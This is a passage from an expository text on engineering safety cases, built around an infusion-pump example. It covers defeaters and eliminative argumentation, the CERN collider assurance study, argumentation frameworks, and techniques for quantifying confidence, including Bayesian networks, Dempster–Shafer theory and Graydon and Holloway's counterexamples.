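Nothing can both catch every bubble and have missed one, but the solver will not detect this contradiction if the trial report calls the part `air_detector` and a hospital's complaint calls it `bubble_sensor`. Labels can also preserve an ambiguity, as when someone labels both a closed valve and a halted motor as `stopped`. Murugesan and colleagues tried to have language models produce the labels, with limited success at the time.

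The completeness check covers only objects that the authors listed in advance. The solver could report that nobody had managed a listed hazard, but it would never report an unlisted one, such as infection from the casing seam. The checks should still be useful, especially for large cases that change often, because the solver can rerun every rule after each edit. The paper reports positive feedback from people who tried the tools on avionics and nuclear cases, but not how many real faults they found.

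### Whether the doubt has only moved

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) states a common view, that all safety argument notations rest on the inductive argumentation Toulmin described. On this view, a safety argument can make its conclusion at most probable. Rushby agrees about the case as a whole, because evidence never guarantees a claim about the world. But he wants all the uncertainty to be in the steps that start from evidence, where people can weigh how much the evidence supports the claim.

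He argues that if some sub-claims only suggest the claim above them, there must be a further premise, *a*, that would turn the step into a deduction, because a step for which nobody can even imagine such a premise is a fallacy. If the authors know anything about *a*, he says, they should have stated it. Otherwise, they cannot say how big the gap is, and a reviewer has nothing to assess.

The last part is too strong. People can estimate how often a method fails without knowing how it will fail next time. If one in ten hazard logs for earlier pumps had later been found to be missing a hazard, the makers could roughly estimate the chance that their own log was missing one, even without knowing which. But they would do better to state that estimate as a claim with evidence than to leave it inside an inductive step, so Rushby's practical advice still holds.

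Graydon considers it unclear whether formalising safety arguments improves them or is worth the cost. Insisting on deduction raises the same question, because rewording a step may only move the doubt about it into a premise. Side-claim B, for example, still rests on the records of the hazard search, and the pump is no safer than before. It is also too easy to make a step deductive. Even the blue-case argument becomes deductive once someone adds the premise that every pump with a blue case is safe.

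Rushby replies that the doubt is now in a sentence that somebody has to defend. The blue case example supports him, because no engineer would sign a statement that every pump with a blue case is safe, though a careless one might accept the original argument. The reply works best where the missing premise is specific. A technician can check in an afternoon whether every bubble has to pass the detector, but nobody had to think about that premise while it was part of an unexplained arrow.

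This approach works less well for the claim "the pump has no other hazards". Rushby discusses a similar problem in science. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and an endless list of other conditions holds. The philosopher Carl Hempel considered such unstated conditions a real difficulty for scientific theories. Safety arguments have the same difficulty, because their authors can never be sure they have listed every condition. Rushby concedes that it is "hubris" to call such a step deductive, but he still prefers authors to assert that they have found all the conditions that matter, because he thinks a definite assertion makes reviewers try harder to refute it.

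That is a prediction about reviewers, and he cites no experiment to support it. The opposite could happen if a tired official accepts "the pump has no other hazards" as settled but would have questioned "two engineers searched for a week and found no others". Bloomfield and Rushby's two-step treatment of evidence is a partial remedy, because the case then contains both the measured claim, about the search, and the useful claim, about the hazards. But no theory of hazard analysis guarantees that the useful claim follows from the measured one. Bloomfield and Rushby weigh the evidence at the useful claim, using measures of how far it favours the claim over its opposite, so some of the induction remains one step higher than their rule suggests.

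The reply therefore succeeds in defending a method for finding omissions, but it does not show that a deductive case deserves more confidence than an inductive one with the same evidence and the same written conditions. Rushby also considers the worry that claims strong enough to imply the conclusion may be too strong for the evidence to support. In that case, he would change the system's design rather than accept a weaker argument. The pump's makers can do that for loose connectors by fitting locking ones, but they cannot change the design to remove a hazard that nobody has thought of.

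## Recording doubts and answering them

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The pump's makers, for example, might test the air detector only with bubbles they expect it to catch. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, raised this problem of confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* compares her criticisms with those of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod accident. He wrote that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", and that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

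In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a system safety mailing list, Leveson argued that a required process is not subject to this bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. Another participant replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that some companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no sign of systematic bias. A fixed process removes one opportunity for bias, but engineers still have to design the tests and interpret the results.

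Even people who work on safety cases take the objection about confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but call this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without the bias.

One approach is to require people to look for reasons why the safety case might be wrong, and to record those reasons in the case with replies. A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby make a systematic search for defeaters part of their method.

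### Three kinds of defeater

The term comes from the American philosopher John Pollock, who studied *defeasible* reasoning, in which a good reason for a belief can lose its force when we learn something new. If a wall looks red, we have a reason to think it is red. Someone could *rebut* this conclusion by showing us the tin of white paint that the decorator used. Or they could *undercut* it by pointing out that a red lamp is shining on the wall. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good guide to its colour.

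Writers on safety cases usually add *undermining* defeaters, which challenge the evidence itself. By a convention that Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, undermining defeaters begin with "but" and the others with "unless". The pump's argument from 1,000 bench trials to "the detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line" could face all three:

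| Kind | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Unless the detector cannot sense very small bubbles |
| Undermining | The evidence | But the testers left 200 failed trials out of the log |
| Undercutting | The argument step | Unless the wards use cloudier fluids than the trials did |

Each kind of doubt needs a different reply. If the detector cannot sense small bubbles, the makers have to change the pump or weaken the claim. If the log is incomplete, they need a new log, though the detector may be fine. If the wards use cloudier fluids, the log may be accurate, but the makers need further trials with those fluids.

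### Arguing by elimination

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this idea to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*, and in 2015 they published a full method called *eliminative argumentation*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, a set of slides by Goodenough (2015), defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as people eliminate doubts.

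An eliminative argument has claims, evidence, defeaters, inference rules and terminators, which mark the end of a branch. An inference rule is an "if … then" statement with an eliminated defeater on one side only. It leads either from evidence to the elimination of a doubt, or from the elimination of doubts to a claim. Part of the pump's argument might look like this:

- Claim: The detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line.
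  - Rebutting defeater: Unless some bubbles on the wards are too small to sense.
    - Evidence: Measurements showing that the detector senses bubbles of every size that occurs on the wards.
      - Undermining defeater: But the measuring instrument was inaccurate.
        - Terminator: Assumed OK.
    - Inference rule: If the detector senses bubbles of every size that occurs on the wards, no bubble there is too small to sense.
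      - Terminator: Is OK.
  - Rebutting defeater: Unless a cloudy fluid hides a bubble from the sensor.
  - Inference rule: If no bubble is too small and no fluid hides one, the detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line.
    - Undercutting defeater: Unless the flow could continue for another reason, such as a stuck valve.

"Assumed OK" ends a branch when the authors consider the answer to a doubt obvious, here because a laboratory had just calibrated the instrument. It is a weak point, because biased authors may consider an answer obvious when it is wrong. "Is OK" ends a branch at an inference rule that is true by its meaning alone, so nobody could undercut it. The doubts about cloudy fluids and other causes have no terminator, so they still count against the claim.

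If confidence is the absence of doubt, thinking of a new doubt seems to make the case worse, even though the team now knows more about the pump. The last doubt in the outline also shows that eliminating doubts does not solve the problem of the unlisted hazard.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, fit this style into their own method with an *exact defeater*, which is the negation of the claim it challenges. In their example, an electrician wants to show that a new light works. The exact defeater is that the light is faulty, and below it are the possible causes: the bulb, the switch or the wiring. Any one of these would make the light faulty, so the electrician has to refute them all. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that merely answering "the light works" with "no, it doesn't" and then "yes, it does" achieves nothing, and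 that each reply has to raise a different concern.

In classical logic, "the pump is not unsafe" is equivalent to "the pump is safe", so an eliminative argument can't prove anything that an ordinary one couldn't. Any advantage lies in what people think of while they write it. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used GSN for its assurance cases from 2010 to 2016 and the eliminative method for its 2018 certification. Judging its own work, the company found that the new method seemed to make the case more honest. CERN has let outsiders publish a much fuller test of the method.

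### The doubts about CERN's collider

The Large Hadron Collider sends two particle beams around a 27-kilometre ring, and a stray beam can damage the machine. A protection system uses about 4,000 monitors to detect problems and should extract the beams within 400 microseconds of a failure. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes an eliminative argument that four engineers wrote about this system from public documents. The argument took 91.9 workdays and has 506 elements, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 items of evidence.

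One claim is that the system takes less than 100 microseconds to pass on a request to extract the beams. The engineers attached four defeaters to this claim, one of which begins "unless the beam permit loop is damaged". They answered that a damaged loop carries no signal, and the system treats a missing signal as a request to extract the beams.

Through the defeaters, the team also found connections between parts of the system. The engineer who wrote about the absorbers, which catch stray particles, could show that they withstand a beam of normal density. But the absorbers do not control the density, so a doubt remained until the team linked it to the part of the argument about beam monitoring. The finished case has six such links between branches, all beneath defeaters.

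Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and confirmed the relevance of 10 doubts that the public documents did not explain in detail. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, makes a stronger claim by calling 10 of the doubts "unmitigated risks". The later wording is safer, because a gap in CERN's public documents does not necessarily mean a gap in the machine's protection.

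Viger and colleagues also calculated what share of the relevant doubts the engineers had found. CERN's experts confirmed all 102 doubts that the engineers had classed as relevant. They also added one new defeater, turned three claims into defeaters, and judged that two doubts the engineers had dismissed were relevant. The engineers had identified 102 of 108, or 94%. This figure is probably too high, because the 108 include only doubts that somebody thought of, and the experts started from the engineers' list. The collider was also a mature, well-documented machine, and Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for newer systems.

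The study shows that a small team can produce a large, detailed set of relevant doubts at little cost compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. Nobody compared writing down defeaters with other ways of looking for faults, so the study does not show that it works better.

### Working out which arguments survive

With 105 defeaters, some of which challenge other defeaters, it can be hard to see which claims still stand. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a general theory of this problem. His *abstract argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others. The theory ignores everything else about the arguments, including their content.

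Take three arguments about the pump:

- **P:** The machine-checked proof shows that the dose limiter never exceeds its limit.
- **D:** The proof is about the source code, and the compiler may have introduced an error.
- **C:** An independent check found that the compiled code behaves as the source code does.

D attacks P, and C attacks D. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. We write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. To find the *grounded set*, we start with the empty set, ∅, and compute F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on until the result stops changing.

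| Round | Set at the start | Arguments it defends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | C | C has no attackers |
| 2 | {C} | C, P | C attacks D, the only attacker of P |
| 3 | {C, P} | C, P | Nothing has changed, so we stop |

The grounded set is {C, P}, so the proof is accepted and the doubt about the compiler is rejected. Without C, the grounded set would be {D}, and the proof would be rejected. Suppose a reviewer adds argument E, that the independent check used a faulty tool. Nothing attacks E, so round 1 gives {E} and round 2 gives {E, D}. P is rejected again, even though E is not about the proof. A computer can trace such effects through hundreds of arguments.

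The calculation is reliable only if people have recorded the right attacks, and it leaves out much of what a reviewer cares about. C defeats D whether the independent check was a complete proof or one hurried test, because the framework has no measure of strength. The framework also does not represent support, so the calculation does not show that the claim about overdose depends on P. Later researchers have added preferences between arguments and distinguished rebutting, undercutting and undermining attacks, but someone still has to supply the preferences.

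The treatment of unattacked arguments is more worrying for safety cases. An argument that nobody has challenged is always in the grounded set, so every argument in an unreviewed case would be accepted, which is the situation Leveson objects to.

Bloomfield and colleagues use this kind of theory only to see which parts of a safety case are still in dispute during development, not to judge the case.

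### What an unanswered doubt does to the rest of the case

Under their rules, each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim with an unanswered defeater is unsupported, and so is every claim above it, because a higher claim is true only if all its sub-claims and its side-claim are true. In the pump's rebuilt argument, the nurse's doubt about the cloudy liquid feed challenges side-claim F, that the trials used a random sample of the wards' fluids. F becomes unsupported, and so do the claims about the detector's miss rate, the risk from air, the total risk and the safety of the pump. The claims about overdose and the alarm remain supported.

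The higher claims could still be true, because the detector might work with the feed. Even if somebody had forged the whole trial log, the detector could still be excellent. Treating a conclusion as false because one of its premises is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

Other methods are less strict:

| Method | Effect of an unanswered doubt |
|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0 | The challenged claim and every claim above it become unsupported |
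| GSN version 3 | Experts judge how far the damage spreads, and will probably redraw the argument |
| Eliminative argumentation | The doubt stays in the argument and adds to the overall doubt |
| Dung's frameworks | The challenged argument is not in the grounded set |

The Assurance 2.0 rule makes it hard to ignore a doubt, because even a vague note prevents the authors from closing the case. But a team near a deadline may, as a result, be reluctant to record doubts or too quick to dismiss them. GSN's rule avoids this problem but relies on the judgement of experts, who may share the authors' bias.

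No rule of this kind identifies every part of the safety case that a doubt affects. If a reviewer doubts that the makers have the right definition of "safe enough", the work below that definition may have been aimed at the wrong target. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this point, but their software spreads doubt only upwards because they see no way to calculate which lower parts need to change.

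Authors can also close a case by accepting a doubt as a *residual doubt*. They must justify tolerating the risk, considering its likelihood and impact. The doubt then counts as false under the rules, although nobody has shown that it is, so reviewers should examine these justifications especially carefully. The word "residual" can mislead, because the engineers in the CERN case used it for doubts they could not answer from public documents, not for risks that CERN had decided to accept.

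People disagree about whether answered doubts belong in the finished document. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar as saying that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But a reviewer who shares an earlier reviewer's doubt will want to know how it was answered. Bloomfield et al.'s software therefore keeps answered doubts, or "refuted defeaters", as commentary that readers can show or hide.

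### What real doubts look like

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories. They searched 20 years of research but found only six usable safety arguments, including some of their own. Their examples are about small drones:

| Category | Example of a doubt |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, but that does not mean it will in the air |
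| Context | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversary | Someone deliberately jams the signal |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

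A list like this can remind a team of doubts it might have missed. The pump makers, for instance, have not yet considered that someone might tamper with the pump. But the categories overlap, and some entries are debatable. Gohar and colleagues class "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems" as the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that past random events change future ones. But a hundred good flights are evidence about how often the drone fails, even though they don't prove that it is safe. The last entry in the table is true of every system, so it gives engineers nothing to investigate.

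The same group found that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work". In *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), they propose a standard form that prompts authors to be more specific. They drew up 16 criteria for documenting a doubt from 46 papers and arranged the form around six questions. A shortened card for the pump might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
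| What? | A cloudy feed may hide bubbles, which challenges the claimed miss rate |
| Why? | The detector uses light, and all the trials used clear saline |
| Who? | A ward nurse raised the doubt, and a sensor engineer assessed it |
| When? | Whenever a ward uses the feed |
| Where? | The optical sensor |
| How? | Run trials with the feed, or forbid its use and accept that staff may sometimes break the rule |

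In their drone example, the doubt concerns a system that combines radar, cameras and radio broadcasts to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would make up for one another's errors. The card records that poorly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse, and that the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun, but this is not possible on every aircraft, so some risk remains.

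A doubt recorded on a card is far more useful to a reviewer than "unless the sensors fail". But Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards only on examples they chose themselves and have not yet tested them with other users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record and answer many minor doubts but leave out the serious ones. A reviewer could not detect this from the cards alone, because they clarify only the doubts that were recorded.

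### When to stop looking

Every answer can raise another doubt, so a team needs a reason to stop. CERN's outside engineers considered their main argument complete when every branch, except for the doubts they could not answer, led to evidence in the documents. Millet and colleagues add that the team tracked how quickly it was creating new defeaters, to judge when it understood the machine well enough to question CERN's experts. A falling rate may mean that few doubts are left, or that the team has run out of ideas. CERN's experts later added a doubt about a part of the monitoring system that the team had not explored.

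Nobody can confirm that a case meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, which requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* is more practical because it ranks the doubts that people have already raised. It ranks them by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. For the pump, the doubt about the cloudy feed would rank near the top because it is plausible and a few days of trials could settle it.

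Ranking helps a team spend its time well, but it includes only doubts that someone has raised, so the same paper recommends that challengers from outside the company try to find flaws in the case. Outsiders are most useful when they know things that the people who wrote the case don't. If the pump's engineers have gone a month without a new doubt, they should show the pump to an infection-control nurse before they stop looking, because the nurse might ask how anyone cleans the seam in the casing.

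## Putting numbers on confidence

Once reviewers have checked an argument's logic and settled the recorded doubts, they can call it sound, but this is only a yes-or-no judgment. Suppose the pump makers had run 500 bench trials of the air detector instead of 1,000, and the reviewers had still accepted the evidence. The argument would still be valid, but everyone should have less confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby want to measure that difference, partly because the makers of a less critical system need to know how much confidence they lose by doing less work.

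Confidence can be expressed in words like "fairly confident", but people interpret them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" meant. They also give the Challenger disaster as an example of numbers doing harm. Beforehand, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold.

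Most numerical methods treat confidence as the probability that a claim is true, as judged by a particular person or group. This is different from a failure rate. For example, someone might have 0.95 confidence in the claim "The detector misses fewer than 3 in 1,000 bubbles", which itself contains a failure rate. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, warn that a manager could easily misread a confidence of 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail.

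### Combining the pump's three claims

Suppose the makers have confidence of 0.99 in the claim about dose, 0.95 in the claim about air and 0.97 in the claim about the alarm. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rest of the argument is certain, so the pump is safe enough if all three claims are true.

If the claims are independent, learning that one is false tells us nothing about the others, and we can multiply:

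0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.912

Without that assumption, we can add the doubts, which are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most their sum, 0.09, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Confidence that all three claims are true is therefore at least 0.91. It is at most 0.95, because all three cannot be more likely to be true than the least likely one.

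Suppose that one mistake, such as loading the wrong software onto the production pumps, would make all three claims false, and that there is a 1% chance it has happened. If the makers allowed for this mistake in each of their three figures, multiplying the figures counts it three times. With the mistake taken out, the figures would be 1, 0.960 and 0.980. Counting it once then gives a chance of 0.99 × 1 × 0.960 × 0.980, or about 0.931, that all three claims are true, which is higher than the original 0.912. But if the makers forgot about the mistake when they chose their figures, the chance falls to 0.99 × 0.912, or about 0.903. This is below the supposed minimum of 0.91 because that minimum was calculated from figures that left out the mistake.

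A shared cause of error matters more when two items of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the bench trials leave a 5% doubt about the detector, an analysis of its optics leaves a 10% doubt, and either alone would establish the claim if it were right. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. But if both share a 4% doubt about whether cloudy fluid hides bubbles, that chance is at least 4%.

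Multiplying also gives low results for large arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that a fragment with seven components needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, whether the calculation multiplied confidences or added doubts. Multiplying the confidence in 500 independent premises, each at 99.9%, would give only 61%.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims support the claim above. The pump's three figures give very different results:

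| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on each other | Add the doubts | At least 0.91 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.912 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Take the average | 0.97 |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 0.99 |
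| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.999985 |

For an argument over hazards, they use an average weighted by each hazard's share of the concern. With equal weights, this gives the pump 0.97. That is the chance that the relevant claim is true if one incident is about to happen and is equally likely to involve dose, air or the alarm. But the pump's argument needs all three claims to be true, and the probability of that is at most 0.95.

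### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets analysts state how claims depend on each other instead of choosing a standard formula. Its nodes are uncertain statements, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of values the nodes pointing to it can take.

For the pump, a node for "wrong software" could point to all three claims. With the figures above, where the makers had allowed for this mistake, the network gives 0.931. New evidence about one claim can also change confidence in the others. Suppose a hospital proves that the claim about air is false. Wrong software accounted for one of the five percentage points of doubt about that claim, so its probability rises from 1% to 20%. Confidence in the alarm claim then falls from 0.97 to 0.78, although nobody has retested the alarm.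 It would have stayed at 0.97 if the makers had treated the claims as independent.

People have to supply all these probabilities, and a node that depends on ten true-or-false statements can need 1,024 of them. They also have to draw the arrows themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a program cannot derive the network from a safety argument, because the argument does not record which sub-claims depend on each other. They recommend networks only for steps where those dependencies are complicated.

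### What 1,000 trials can show

The 0.95 for air comes from the bench trials, which the rebuilt argument used to support a miss rate below 3 in 1,000. To find that bound, the makers solve for the miss rate p at which 1,000 catches in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

For a large number of clean trials, n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The same log supports a miss rate below 1% with more than 99.99% confidence, but a rate below 0.1% with only 63%. Strictly, these percentages describe how often the test would expose a detector worse than claimed. To turn them into the probability that this detector is good enough, the makers also need an estimate, from before the trials, of how good it was likely to be.

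The calculation depends on side-claim F, that the trials were independent and a random sample of conditions on the wards. Zhao, Banks and colleagues add in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that the mix of demands on the system must stay the same. If the makers are only 90% confident that these assumptions hold, and count the claim as unsupported otherwise, their 0.95 becomes about 0.86 and the product for the pump falls from 0.912 to 0.82.

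Testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Airliners must have no more than about one critical failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, then after the same test it is likely to run another 10n hours without a critical failure.

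That earlier confidence has to be based on something, such as a proof or a careful development process. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues use, people state only the earlier beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them. Suppose the machine-checked proof gives the makers 90% confidence that the pump's dose limiter never fails, and they have no view on how often it fails if that is wrong. After 1,000 realistic runs without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 1 in 25,000. If they had treated every failure rate as equally likely before the test, the expected rate would be about 1 in 1,000.

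### How far the evidence favours the claim

People can be very confident in a claim after seeing some evidence just because they were confident before. *Confirmation measures* are meant to isolate what the evidence adds. One, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after seeing the evidence to confidence before. In base 10, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm".

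Another comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose a good detector misses 1 bubble in 10,000. It then has a 90% chance of catching 1,000 in a row. How strongly the clean log favours a good detector depends on what a bad one would be like:

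| The bad detector | Its chance of a clean log | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 bubble in 100 | 0.004% | 4.3 |
| Misses 1 bubble in 1,000 | 37% | 0.4 |
| Is as good in saline but misses bubbles in cloudy fluid | 90% | 0 |

The log is excellent evidence against the first bad detector, but the trials used only saline, so it is no evidence against the last. Another 10,000 saline trials would not change that. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a team should look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and for evidence of a different kind from what it already has.

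Psychologists have found that people handle probabilities badly. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the interpretation that participants were sensibly judging which description the evidence supported more. If so, reviewers may be suited to judging the weight of evidence, but they would still give wrong answers when a method requires them to estimate probabilities.

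### Leaving room for ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. *Dempster–Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting people leave some of their belief uncommitted. The *belief* in a claim is the amount committed to it, and the claim's *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief that it is false.

Suppose the bench report commits 0.9 to "the detector works" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. A complaint from a ward commits 0.5 to "it doesn't work" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. To combine them, we multiply each pair:

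| | Complaint: doesn't work (0.5) | Complaint: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bench report: works (0.9)** | Contradiction: 0.45 | Works: 0.45 |
| **Bench report: uncommitted (0.1)** | Doesn't work: 0.05 | Uncommitted: 0.05 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the remaining values by 0.55 so that they add up to 1. Belief that the detector works is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Belief that it doesn't is about 0.09, so the plausibility that it works is about 0.91.

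A safety engineer would most want to investigate the discarded 0.45, because it means that two sources disagree. The rule can give absurd results when they disagree strongly. Suppose one engineer gives 0.99 to a faulty valve and 0.01 to a faulty sensor, while another gives 0.99 to a faulty motor and 0.01 to the sensor. The rule's result is that the sensor is certainly at fault, although both engineers thought this very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, made this objection with a medical example.

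*Subjective logic* is a related method that splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use it to give every part of a GSN diagram a numerical meaning, so that the diagram determines the calculation. Given r observations for a claim and s against it, their usual formulas are:

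- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The pump's clean log gives belief 0.998, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.002. These figures suit the claim that the detector will catch the next bubble under the same conditions. Applying them to the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 bubble in 10,000 would be a serious mistake, because the same log gives only about 10% confidence in that claim.

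This method attaches two opinions to each arrow from support to a claim: how far to believe the claim if the support holds, and how far if it doesn't. This gives GSN's arrows something like the qualifier in Toulmin's layout, which they otherwise lack. Herd and colleagues combine sub-claims differently depending on whether all must be true, any one is enough, or several sources bear on the same claim. In their worked example, each arrow had a belief of 0.95. Even with complete belief in every item of evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86, and the other 0.14 was uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, the figures were 0.74 for belief, 0.05 for disbelief and 0.21 for uncertainty.

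Several of these calculations assume that the sources of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for example when several measurements use the same data. People also have to supply more opinions as the argument grows.

### Confidence without exact numbers

Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the reasons for confidence from the main argument. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, call the two parts a *safety argument*, which breaks down the safety goal, and a *confidence argument*, which justifies trusting that breakdown and its evidence. For the pump, the safety argument would cite the log of 1,000 trials. The confidence argument would give reasons to believe that the log is genuine and that the bubbles in the trials resembled those on the wards. In GSN, the small black square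 on an arrow can refer readers to the confidence argument. Separating the two keeps the main argument short and needs no numbers, but a hurried reader can skip the part that contains most of the doubts.

Diemert and Weber's Certus is a small programming language in which people describe their confidence in words such as "low" or "high". Each word stands for a *fuzzy set*, a range with blurred edges. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", while those between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 count partly. Users also write the rules for combining these words. In an argument about a car's adaptive cruise control, one rule capped the confidence from a source code inspection at "high", however good it was. A reviewer can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is harder with a Dempster–Shafer formula.

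Users can still choose a bad rule. One built into Certus scores the words from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and takes the average. If the makers were "certain" about dose and air but had "zero" confidence in the alarm, the average would be 4, or "high". They could avoid this by taking the lowest of the three scores instead.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) go further and allow only the values "true", "false" and "uncertain". A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if someone can control or monitor what it describes well enough to treat it as an assumption. If the justification for a step is not true, the step's conclusion is uncertain. They warn that probabilities can suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. But their method cannot distinguish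 a small doubt from a large one, which was the reason for wanting to measure confidence.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016, republished in a journal in 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the original example, then changed it to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse.

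They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. None of the other three passed the test, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had one they could not adapt.

In six techniques, good evidence could hide bad evidence. In one example, a technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.801 for sufficient support when there was good evidence for each of 21 hazards. Changing the evidence for one hazard from good to very bad lowered the score only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable.

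Three techniques were sensitive to how analysts divided the hazards. In the same example, Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable.

Three techniques had problems of their own:

- In one Bayesian network, confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%.
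- Another network considered how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. It gave identical results for two systems, although one had 100,000 times the risk of the other.
- A questionnaire about hazard logs asked whether information on the staff's competence existed. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could score very well, because their record counted as information.

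Only two of the techniques came with empirical evaluation. For one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated the task. But the same students' answers had been used to set up the technique. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts who had seen a presentation agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

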